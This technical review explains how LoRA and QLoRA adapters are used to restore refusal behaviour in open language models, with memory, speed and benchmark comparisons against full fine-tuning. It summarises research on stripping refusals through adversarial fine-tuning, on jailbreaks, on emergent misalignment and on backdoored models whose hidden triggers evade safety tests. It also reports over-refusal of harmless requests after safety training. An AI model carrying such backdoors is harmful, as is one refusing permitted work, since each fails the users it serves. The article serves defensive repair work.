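# Repairing safety failures with LoRA and QLoRA adapters on selected layers

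## Adapters, frozen weights and the idea of a partial repair

Adapter repair is a way to correct unsafe behaviour in a language model. Engineers freeze the model's existing weights and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter, which they add to some or all of its layers. The method is usually used on models that answer requests they should refuse, either because they never learned to refuse them or because later training weakened or removed that behaviour. Most experiments use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their findings may not hold for smaller or larger models.

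A language model of this kind is a transformer, a stack of near-identical layers numbered from input to output. A vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through the stack, and each layer adds a correction to it. The attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, its value matrix extracts what those tokens contribute, and its output matrix turns the combined contributions into an update to the vector. The MLP part then processes each token separately. Its gate and up matrices each expand the vector to a greater width, the gate's result scales the up matrix's result entry by entry, and the down matrix returns the product to the original width.

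These seven matrices, or modules, hold nearly all of a layer's weights, and a model with 32 layers has 224 of them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seven modules as units of measurement to study how refusal collapses.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. For each example, the training program computes how improbable the model made the desired answer, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter that figure (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to make the answer more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update is as large as the model. Teaching a 7-billion-parameter model perhaps a few thousand refusals can mean adjusting up to 7 billion numbers, and nothing in the procedure limits the effects to refusals.

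### The LoRA update

Nearly all the repair work uses one kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess: the change a model needs for a new task is far simpler than the model itself. So they left each pretrained matrix W alone and learned a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices multiplied together:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If the frozen weight matrix W has d rows and k columns, then the adapter's matrices B and A are d by r and r by k. The person training the adapter chooses the rank r in advance, usually far below d and k. An input vector goes through W as before. It also goes through A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then through B, which turns those numbers into a correction of length d that is added to W's output. Whatever the input, the correction lies in the same subspace of at most r dimensions. At rank 1, the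 adapter computes a single feature of the input and adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by that feature's value.

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by the rank r reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and kept it fixed.

Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. The product BA is then zero, so training begins from exactly the model that needs the repair. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B is a multiple of A's output and the gradient for A is a multiple of B. With only B at zero, B changes on the first step and A can change on the second.

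A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in an adapter as r(n_in + n_out), where r is the rank and n_in and n_out are the matrix's input and output dimensions. At rank 8, that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. The adapter grows in proportion to its rank, and at rank 2,048 its two matrices together have as many weights as the original matrix.

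BA has the same shape as W, so an engineer can add it to W after training without slowing the model, and subtract it later to undo the change. LoRA can also be applied to any subset of the weight matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP frozen, to keep the method simple and train fewer parameters. LoRA was therefore applied selectively from the start, though for reasons unrelated to safety.

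### QLoRA

QLoRA is LoRA applied to a frozen model whose weights are stored at about 4 bits each instead of 16. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that it could fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

Storing a weight in four bits means rounding it to one of 16 values. Pretrained weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, so Dettmers and colleagues took the 16 values from the quantiles of a normal distribution. Many are close to zero, where most weights lie, few are at the extremes, and one is exactly zero. They named this format 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. The program divides a matrix into blocks of 64 weights, then divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block. It rounds each result to the nearest of the 16 values, a rule set out in *LQ-LoRA* (2023). For example, in a block whose largest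 absolute value is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25, which is then rounded to the nearest of the 16 values.

Each block also needs to keep its divisor so that the weights can be recovered. A 32-bit divisor for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantisation rounds the divisors to 8 bits each, with one 32-bit divisor for every group of 256, and cuts the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight. The total is then about 4.13 bits per weight.

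QLoRA uses the 4-bit numbers only for storage. To use a matrix, the program converts it back to a 16-bit format (dequantising), multiplies the input by it and adds the output of the adapter, whose weights are always in 16 bits. The conversion does not recover the precision lost in rounding, so the frozen model under a QLoRA adapter differs slightly from the one its developer released.

In the backward pass, the gradient has to travel through the frozen matrices too. An adapter in layer 10 affects the answer only through layers 11 and up, so its gradient must pass through all the frozen matrices in those layers. The program dequantises them again for this calculation but doesn't change them, and it computes weight gradients only for the adapters. QLoRA also uses a paged optimiser, which moves the optimiser's working data to ordinary computer memory when the graphics card runs short of its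 own. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes the same NF4 storage, double quantisation and paging three years after QLoRA was introduced.

### Bottleneck adapters and IA3

The older design is the bottleneck adapter from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019). Each layer gets two of these small networks, one after the attention part and one after the MLP. Each adapter projects its input from width d down to a much smaller width m, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to d, and adds the result to the input. Its starting weights are near zero, so at first it barely changes its input. It has 2md + d + m weights, or 69,640 when d = 4096 and m = 8, which is close to the rank-8 LoRA adapter above. On the GLUE language benchmark, Houlsby and colleagues scored 80.0 with 3.6% added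 parameters per task, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning of the same BERT model. Because of the nonlinear function, the adapter can't be merged into the existing weights, so the model has to run it as an extra step. Hu and colleagues measured 20.7% to 30.3% more delay on GPT-2 medium when it handled one short input at a time.

IA3, from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022), is smaller still. It learns three vectors per layer, which multiply the keys, the values and the inner activations of the MLP entry by entry, and it adds no matrices. All three vectors start at one, so again nothing changes before training. For a single task, the scaling can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices, so it adds no computation when the model runs. On T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, IA3 trains about 0.02% of the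 parameters, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that LoRA trains 16 times as many. IA3 beat LoRA and full fine-tuning in the 2022 paper, but the tests were classification and multiple-choice tasks with 20 to 70 training examples, which are very different from refusing a harmful request.

### What goes wrong with a model's safety

Some models never learned to refuse harmful requests. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a harmful request may well be an answer to it. Models trained for long reasoning often need a separate safety stage afterwards, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) starts from the claim that this stage tends to damage their reasoning.

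Other models learned to refuse harmful requests and then lost that behavior through fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 adversarial examples for less than $0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary instruction data without harmful content also weakened refusal, though less. Guo and colleagues found a worse effect from harmless data. After training on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost all harmful prompts gave harmful answers to as many as 85.7% of them, while accuracy on a science question set fell by only about 10%.

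A few safety examples brought the refusals back. Even starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening, without changing any weights, cut harmful answers by 50%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the request as harmful and that only the link between this representation and refusal has broken. If they are right, this failure suits a small repair better than most, because the model has little to relearn. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines a more awkward variant, in which the training data pair harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with normal answers. A developer trying to reduce wrongful refusals might collect much the same data.

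Even models that handle plain requests well are vulnerable to jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a harmful question in a story, a role or some other frame. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the released chat versions of three models on WildJailbreak, a set of such prompts, before attempting any repair. The share of harmful answers was 40.05% for Qwen2.5-7B, 18.30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 56.70% for Mistral-7B v0.3.

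In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of the research that such a model may still refuse direct harmful requests, so a test made up of these requests can miss the problem.

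The hardest case is a hidden trigger, where someone trains the model to behave well until a particular cue appears. The cue can be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety tests. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising their trigger. There is no obvious reason why an adapter trained with the same objectives would do better, at least when the repairer does not know the trigger.

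### Training a refusal and measuring it

The simplest repair is refusal training, which is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers. It uses the ordinary objective of making the given answer more probable, and the training data contains no examples of answers to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, supplies both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train on a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimise

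−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model (normally the starting point), and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred answer, measured relative to the reference model, rises compared with that of the rejected answer. A larger β penalises drift from the reference more heavily. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get more weight, and when Rafailov and colleagues left that weighting out, the model could degenerate. Adapters suit this objective because the frozen model with the adapter switched off is the reference.

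Preference pairs for safety work are easy to generate. For each prompt, *QA-LIGN* (2025) takes the preferred answer from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and the rejected answer from an uncensored variant of the same model.

The main measure of success is the harmful rate, the share of harmful test prompts whose answers a judge, usually another language model, rates harmful. Many papers call it the attack success rate. Judges differ in strictness. The judge used by Guo and colleagues labels each answer safe or unsafe, whereas Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 330 prompts from 1 to 5 and counted only those scored 5 as harmful. A harmful rate of 20% in one paper may therefore describe a worse model than 30% in another, and comparisons mean little unless the judge and prompts are the same.

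A model that refuses everything has a harmful rate of zero, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This requires a separate set of harmless prompts, preferably ones that sound alarming. Safety training can cause over-refusal. Mou and colleagues read the answers of models that had undergone full fine-tuning on safety data alone and found that these models frequently refused harmless questions.

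### A small update and a confined update

Putting LoRA on selected layers restricts the update in two ways. The update is small, with few trainable parameters and low rank, and it changes only some layers. Either restriction can be applied without the other. For example, rank-8 adapters on 256 matrices of 4096 by 4096 have exactly as many trainable parameters as one such matrix trained in full, but the adapters make a low-rank change to all 256 matrices, while full training can change the one matrix in any way.

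The evidence on the size of the update is also separate from the evidence on which layers to train. Mou and colleagues compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which bears on size but doesn't show which layers matter. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* reports that rank 1 is enough and that the middle layers are the best to train, but these are separate findings, and someone could accept either one and doubt the other.

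Even a small adapter can make a model less safe. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reviews research finding that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training ordinary LoRA adapters on school mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA lessened the early collapse of refusal but protected less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

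The case for limiting training to selected layers goes back to image recognition. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted trained image models to changes in their inputs or labels by training only some of the layers on a small amount of new data. Every weight in those layers could change, with no low-rank matrices, so the experiments tested the effect of layer selection by itself. On corrupted images, training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3 percentage points on average. On tissue scans from new hospitals, training only the embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for training the whole network.

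The best layers to tune depended on what had changed. Early layers suited damaged inputs, middle layers suited new subtypes of familiar objects, and the last layer suited changed labels. Lee and colleagues argue that tuning only some layers helps when data is scarce because full fine-tuning overwrites things the network already had right. The advantage shrank as they added examples. Their automatic rule for choosing layers, based on gradient size, beat full fine-tuning but not choosing by hand.

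None of this involved a language model or a refusal, but it gives some reason to doubt that safety repair is a matter of finding and fixing one set of safety layers. If the right layers depend on the kind of change, then a hidden trigger and a weakened refusal may need repairs at different depths. Evidence from ordinary instruction tuning even counts against confining adapters to selected layers, since Dettmers and colleagues had to put them on every linear module to match full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. A fair test of confinement in safety repair would move the adapter to other layers while keeping the data and the number of trainable weights the same.

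## Memory and speed against full fine-tuning

People usually train an adapter instead of the full model to save memory and time, and they can calculate most of the saving in advance. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 8.03 billion parameters, of which 6.98 billion are in its 32 layers. The other 1.05 billion are in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

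### A memory budget for Llama 3.1 8B

Full fine-tuning normally uses the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. In the standard mixed-precision set-up, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each running average, or 16 bytes in total. A model with 8.03 billion parameters therefore needs 128.5 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics card can hold. Some set-ups need less memory. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a measurement of about 60 GB for LLaMA-2-7B, roughly 9 bytes a parameter, which is close to what a run needs with everything in 16 bits.

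A frozen weight needs no gradient and no optimiser data, so LoRA holds the model at 2 bytes a parameter, or 16.1 GB. The adapter's size follows from the formula r(n_in + n_out). In each layer of this model, the query and output matrices are 4096 by 4096, the key and value matrices run from 4096 to 1024, and the three MLP matrices run between 4096 and 14,336. The input and output dimensions add up to

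2 × 8,192 + 2 × 5,120 + 3 × 18,432 = 81,920

At rank 16, the adapters have 1,310,720 trainable parameters per layer, or 41.9 million across 32 layers and 21.0 million across 16. Unlike the frozen base weights, these parameters need gradients and optimiser data. At 16 bytes per parameter, they take 0.67 GB for 32 layers or 0.34 GB for 16.

QLoRA stores the 6.98 billion layer weights at about 4.13 bits each, which takes 3.60 GB. The embedding and output matrices usually stay at 16 bits and take another 2.10 GB, for a total of 5.70 GB. Those two matrices hold 13% of the parameters but take up 37% of the memory.

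| Method | Model weights | Adapter and its optimiser data | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128.5 GB, including gradients and optimiser data | none | 128.5 GB |
| LoRA, 32 layers | 16.1 GB | 0.67 GB | 16.7 GB |
| LoRA, 16 layers | 16.1 GB | 0.34 GB | 16.4 GB |
| QLoRA, 32 layers | 5.7 GB | 0.67 GB | 6.4 GB |
| QLoRA, 16 layers | 5.7 GB | 0.34 GB | 6.0 GB |

Freezing the model saves 112 GB of memory. Adapting only half the layers saves another third of a gigabyte, about 2% of the LoRA total and 5% of the QLoRA total, so saving parameter memory is a poor reason to adapt fewer layers.

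The original papers reported similar savings on larger models. Hu and colleagues cut the training memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 65-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues fitted on one 48 GB card would have needed more than 780 GB for full fine-tuning. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B needs about 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB with rank-16 LoRA.

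### Activations

The budget omits activations, the intermediate results saved from the forward pass for the backward pass. Their size depends mainly on the number of tokens in a batch, and freezing the weights does much less to reduce it. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) reports memory use for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, on eight H100 graphics cards. The LoRA run used 68.0 GiB per card with 16 examples on each. Full fine-tuning used only 57.6 GiB per card with 32 examples on each, because its code split the model and optimiser data across the eight cards.

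The choice of layers affects how much memory the activations take. Layers below the lowest adapted layer have nothing to train, so the program can discard their activations as soon as it has used them. With adapters in layers 9 to 24 of a 32-layer model, it keeps activations for 24 layers instead of 32. These include layers 25 to 32, because the gradient passes through them to reach the adapters.

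Many training runs already reduce activation memory with gradient checkpointing, which stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In those runs, placing the adapters in later layers saves much less memory.

### Compute per token

In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass carries the gradient back to each matrix's input and calculates the gradient of its weights. Each of these steps takes about 2N more operations over the whole model, for a total of about 6N per token.

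LoRA skips the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, which leaves about 4N floating-point operations per token, two-thirds of the total for full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, derives the same ratio for a single square matrix and includes the adapter's operations. For width n and rank r, full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-adds per token and LoRA takes 2n² + 6nr. With n = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67.4% of the operations of full fine-tuning, so the adapter adds less than one percentage point.

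If the adapters are only in layers 9 to 24, the forward pass still runs through the whole model and takes 2N FLOPs per token. The backward pass runs from layer 32 down to layer 9, which is 24 of the 32 layers, so it takes 1.5N instead of 2N. The total is 3.5N, an eighth less than the 4N needed for LoRA in every layer.

The position of the lowest adapter sets this figure, and the number of adapters hardly affects it. Sixteen adapted layers at the top of the model need 3N, while one adapted layer at the very bottom needs 4N. Checkpointing adds a second forward pass through every layer that the backward pass visits:

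| Trained layers | Operations per token | With checkpointing |
|---|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 6N | 8N |
| LoRA in layers 1 to 32 | 4N | 6N |
| LoRA in layers 9 to 24 | 3.5N | 5N |
| LoRA in layers 17 to 32 | 3N | 4N |

These counts leave out the attention scores, which involve no weights and take a growing share of the work as texts get longer. They also spread N evenly over the layers, as if the model had no embedding or output matrix, and exclude the adapters' own operations. Excluding the adapters' operations is the most serious omission on real hardware, although it seems harmless in theory.

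### Measured training speed

Based on operation counts alone, LoRA should process 1.5 times as many tokens per second as full fine-tuning. In the OpenVLA runs, LoRA processed 224.6 examples per second and full fine-tuning processed 157.4, a ratio of 1.43, though the runs differed in batch size and in how they divided work between GPUs. Hu and colleagues reported a 25% speedup on GPT-3.

LoRA can be slower than full fine-tuning on small models. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100. With 512-token texts, GPT2-XL took 98 milliseconds for the forward pass and 124 for the backward pass with LoRA, against 62 and 115 with full fine-tuning. Ko didn't time the optimiser step, where full fine-tuning has far more weights to update, so these figures slightly overstate its speed advantage.

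An adapter's two thin matrices need very little arithmetic, but they slow the layer down because the graphics card runs each as a separate operation that reads or writes the layer's large activations again. Zhu and colleagues found that adding LoRA to a frozen 4096 by 4096 matrix lowered its throughput by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. Rank 16 and rank 32 gave nearly the same result, so a lower rank wouldn't have helped.

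Those losses are large enough to cancel the theoretical saving. If a frozen matrix takes one unit of time for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, the same matrix with an adapter takes about 1.67 and 1.56, or 3.2 in total, while full fine-tuning takes about 3. The adapter slows wider matrices, such as those in the MLP, proportionately less. Fusing the small operations recovers some of the time. Zhu and colleagues' fused version ran 1.27 times as fast on average as the standard LoRA implementation.

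Adapting fewer layers saves memory and time because there are fewer adapters and, if the lowest layers have none, the backward pass is shorter. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, measured the two effects separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 without checkpointing, with adapters in about a third of the layers. Each step was 1.08 times as fast as with LoRA in every layer when the adapted layers included the first, and 1.41 times as fast when the lowest adapter was halfway up the model. The operation counts imply no speedup in the first case and a speedup of 4N/3N = 1.33 in the second. Having fewer adapters plausibly accounts for the rest.

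A repairer can also run the frozen lower half only once per training text. Its output for each text never changes, so the program can save it in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and reuse it later. This reduces the computation from 3N to 2N after the first epoch. The expected speedup from these counts over three epochs is 12N/7N = 1.71, and Zuo and colleagues measured 1.72. The saved outputs take up about 21 GB of ordinary computer memory for 5,000 texts of 512 tokens. The method works only if the lower half contains no random dropout.

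Other measurements suggest that removing adapters can speed up training more than it did in Zuo and colleagues' test. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports a speedup of about 1.25 times on LLaMA-2-7B when half the layers, including the initial ones, have adapters. *Aletheia* (2026), which chooses half the layers by gradient size, reports a speedup of 15% to 28%. The gain probably depends on how many modules per layer have adapters and how efficiently the software runs them, so timing a few dozen steps of the repair would be a better guide than any of these figures.

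### Why QLoRA can be slower

QLoRA does the same arithmetic as LoRA and also spends time converting each 4-bit matrix back to 16 bits, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass.

Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, compared the speed of 16-bit LoRA and QLoRA on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. LoRA completed 21.9% more steps per second than QLoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, and between 16.6% and 41.8% more on four smaller models. Each figure comes from a single timing session. When Islam repeated other comparisons, the margin varied by up to 8 percentage points between sessions, so the finding that LoRA is faster is more reliable than the exact percentages.

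Peak memory on Qwen2.5-7B was 19.06 GiB with LoRA and 10.04 GiB with QLoRA. The 9.02 GiB difference exactly matches the calculated difference in weight storage, so activations and everything else took about 5 GiB with either method. QLoRA's training steps are slower, but it is worth using when the 16-bit model doesn't fit on the GPU. If the model does fit, QLoRA's only benefit is spare memory.

Stopping the backward pass early also helps a 4-bit model, because the program skips the second conversion of the lower layers. Islam tried this on the 1.4-billion-parameter model phi-1.5, adapting only the top 70% of its layers. With checkpointing on, stopping early raised throughput by 5.6%. With checkpointing off, the whole setup ran 42% faster than QLoRA and used 23% less memory. But average accuracy on eight commonsense tests was 71.2%, compared with 75.6% when every layer had adapters. None of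 these timing studies measured refusals, so the effect on refusals of moving a safety repair to higher layers is unknown.

For most repairs, the choice of layers should depend on which ones repair the model best, because choosing them to save memory or time gains little. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) gives timings for QLoRA on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices, using one A100 and checkpointing. A step on four texts of 1,024 tokens took 1.08 seconds, and peak memory was 14.26 GB, of which optimiser data made up 77 MB. At that rate, one pass through 4,000 refusal examples takes 18 minutes. Confining the adapters to layers that need 5N operations instead of 6N might save three minutes.

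### Serving a repaired model

A merged adapter adds no delay, but each merged version is a full set of weights, 16 GB in this example.

Merging also rounds the weights. The common 16-bit format bf16 has a gap of about 0.00012 between neighbouring values near 0.02, so if an adapter changes a weight of 0.02 by less than half that gap, the change disappears. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares 51 trained adapters in merged and unmerged form. Under a rule set in advance, an adapter passed if its two forms gave the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and differed by no more than 0.02 on each of three headline rates. Only three adapters passed. Most of the differences in the rates were small, but a safety test run on the unmerged adapter doesn't exactly measure the merged model's behaviour.

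If an adapter is kept separate from the model's weights, an engineer can replace it, or remove it to compare behaviour with and without the repair. Adapters are also small. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports a total of 6.8 GB for 260 adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, or 26 MB each. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can hold many adapters beside a single copy of the model and use different ones for different requests in the same batch. This flexibility is a risk for a safety repair, because any request that the server runs without the adapter gets the unrepaired model.

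Running an adapter alongside the model slows its responses. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) served Qwen3-8B to one user at a time on part of a Blackwell graphics card, using vLLM, a widely used serving program. One rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time when the model was in 16 bits, 26% in 8 bits and 43% in 4 bits. The adapter's small operations take about as long in every format, so they add a larger percentage when the model itself runs faster. Tran and Yu wrote a plugin that overlaps these operations with the main multiplication. On an H100, it cut the time the adapter added per layer from 53 to 12 microseconds.

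An adapter in half the layers should cause roughly half the delay, provided the serving program skips the other layers. Merging the adapter avoids the delay, but it is riskier on a model stored in 8 or 4 bits. The gaps between neighbouring values are much wider in these formats, and Tran and Yu warn that rounding can erase a small update completely.

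## Safety gained and capability lost against full fine-tuning

Mou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained three chat models with each method to refuse the same harmful requests. Full fine-tuning removed almost every harmful answer but badly lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks. LoRA left a few more harmful answers but kept most scores close to their original levels.

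### Refusal training and DPO on three chat models

The safety data were about 4,000 jailbreak prompts from the training split of SafeEdit, a public dataset. They cover nine kinds of harm and 15 kinds of jailbreak. Each prompt has a safe answer, written by GPT-4, and an unsafe one, so the same prompts work for refusal training and for DPO. Mou and colleagues ran full fine-tuning twice with each objective, once on the safety data alone and once with 12,000 ordinary examples mixed in. The LoRA runs used only the safety data, usually at rank 8.

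Llama Guard 2 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The main tests of ordinary ability were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MATH-500, 500 competition maths problems. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, then the MMLU score and the MATH-500 score.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 / 70.43 / 71.2 | 18.30 / 54.48 / 45.8 | 56.70 / 56.81 / 10.0 |
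| Refusal training, full, safety data | 0.05 / 67.22 / 60.4 | 0.05 / 9.34 / 32.6 | 0.00 / 6.25 / 0.4 |
| Refusal training, full, mixed data | 16.25 / 68.84 / 61.4 | 15.30 / 63.41 / 42.0 | 29.35 / 55.50 / 14.4 |
| Refusal training, LoRA, safety data | 7.80 / 69.47 / 70.2 | 0.45 / 53.49 / 45.6 | 7.15 / 53.36 / 12.6 |
| DPO, full, safety data | 15.95 / 69.98 / 66.4 | 6.45 / 11.83 / 45.8 | 0.05 / 0.16 / 0.6 |
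| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95 / 70.50 / 69.2 | 21.15 / 54.98 / 47.4 | 37.20 / 53.04 / 11.4 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.40 / 70.20 / 71.6 | 11.15 / 54.40 / 46.2 | 40.00 / 55.12 / 11.8 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, full refusal training cut the harmful rate from 40.05% to 0.05%, or one answer in 2,000, and LoRA cut it to 7.80%. The model solved 54 fewer of the 500 maths problems after full training and five fewer after LoRA. The LoRA drop is well within the chance variation on a test of this size (about two percentage points either way). Llama's conversation quality also fell more with full training. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, fell from 7.43 to 6.06 with full refusal training and to 7.31 with LoRA.

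LoRA reduced capability on some models. Mistral lost 3.5 points on MMLU. In a separate test by Mou and colleagues, LoRA cut Qwen2.5-14B's harmful rate from 29.55% to 6.10% but lowered its scores by 2.2 points on MMLU and 3.8 on MATH-500. Full refusal training cut the 14B model's harmful rate to 0.10% but lowered its MMLU score by 30 points. The larger model also needed a higher LoRA rank, 16, for its best result. This comparison excludes reasoning models, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman cover in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*.

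Mixing in ordinary data is the usual way to protect a model's ability during full fine-tuning, but it worked poorly here. It recovered only one point of Qwen's lost maths score, and the harmful rate rose to 16.25%, so LoRA did better on both measures. Mou and colleagues also tried three sources of ordinary data, and ratios from one to five ordinary examples per safety example. The mixtures that preserved more ability lost some of the safety gain. An engineer using full fine-tuning therefore has to search for a tolerable mixture, which can take many runs, while the LoRA runs needed no such search.

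With DPO, LoRA was less safe than full training on the same data for all three models. The harmful rates were 29.40% with LoRA against 15.95% with full training on Qwen, 11.15% against 6.45% on Llama, and 40.00% against 0.05% on Mistral. But full DPO severely reduced Mistral's capability, lowering its MT-Bench score from 6.55 to 2.04 and its score on a set of programming tasks by almost half. On Llama, full DPO left the maths score unchanged and barely moved MT-Bench. Only MMLU fell sharply, from 54.48 to 11.83, and that figure is somewhat misleading.

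### Lost knowledge, refusals and wrong formats

Mou and colleagues count an MMLU answer as correct only if it starts with the right letter. A refusal scores as wrong, and so does a correct answer that opens with a sentence of explanation. Picking one of the four letters at random for every question would score about 25. Scores of 9.34 and 11.83 are far below that, so the models must often have failed to give a letter at all. This fits the wrongful refusals that Mou and colleagues found when they read the answers.

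Even the untouched Llama loses some points on MMLU because of answer format. It scored 54.48 before the mixed-data run, while *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.43 for the same model with different testing software. The mixed-data run raised the score to 63.41, but its 12,000 general examples more likely taught the model to answer in the expected form than taught it that much about 57 subjects.

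So most of Llama's 45-point fall is probably a change in behaviour rather than a loss of knowledge. Users would still find such a model close to useless, but a little harmless training data might be enough to restore it. The falls in maths and conversation are better evidence of lost ability, because those tests don't depend on the first letter of the answer. But refusals also count as failures on those tests, and Mou and colleagues don't report them separately.

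The reported results also include no over-refusal rate for any run. LoRA's steady exam scores show that the repaired models still answer plain exam questions, but not how they handle harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process.

### Comparing the methods at equal safety

Full refusal training and LoRA stopped at different levels of safety, so some of the difference in ability may come from how far each run trained the model to refuse. This may be true even of Llama, where full training lowered the maths score by 13 points although the harmful rates were nearly equal (0.05% with full training and 0.45% with LoRA). Once a model refuses nearly everything harmful, further training hardly changes the harmful rate but can go on damaging the model. The full runs lasted three epochs, and if Llama had already reached 0.45% during the first, the remaining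 training was more than it needed to match LoRA's safety. Harmful rates and test scores from several points during each run would show whether this happened, but Mou and colleagues give results only for the finished models.

Their three-round test is closer to a matched comparison. They divided the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and introduced one group per round, as a developer might when new attacks keep appearing. The LoRA models received refusal training in each round. They compared these models with full DPO, which had the best balance of safety and ability among the full fine-tuning runs.

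Some of the intermediate models from the two methods happen to be almost equally safe:

| Model | Training so far | Harmful rate | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA refusal training, two rounds | 21.70% | 70.00 | 70.4 | 7.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full DPO, three rounds | 21.35% | 69.75 | 70.0 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA refusal training, one round | 10.80% | 54.06 | 45.8 | 7.39 |
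| Llama 3.1 8B | Full DPO, two rounds | 10.70% | 52.87 | 45.2 | 7.48 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning preserved ability about equally well at these levels of safety. This isn't a clean test, because the pairs differ in objective as well as in method. But it suggests that training strength explains much of the large differences in the single-run results. LoRA did better with further training. By the third round, it had reduced Llama's harmful rate to 1.50% with MMLU at 53.70, while full DPO had reached 8.65% with MMLU at 44.65.

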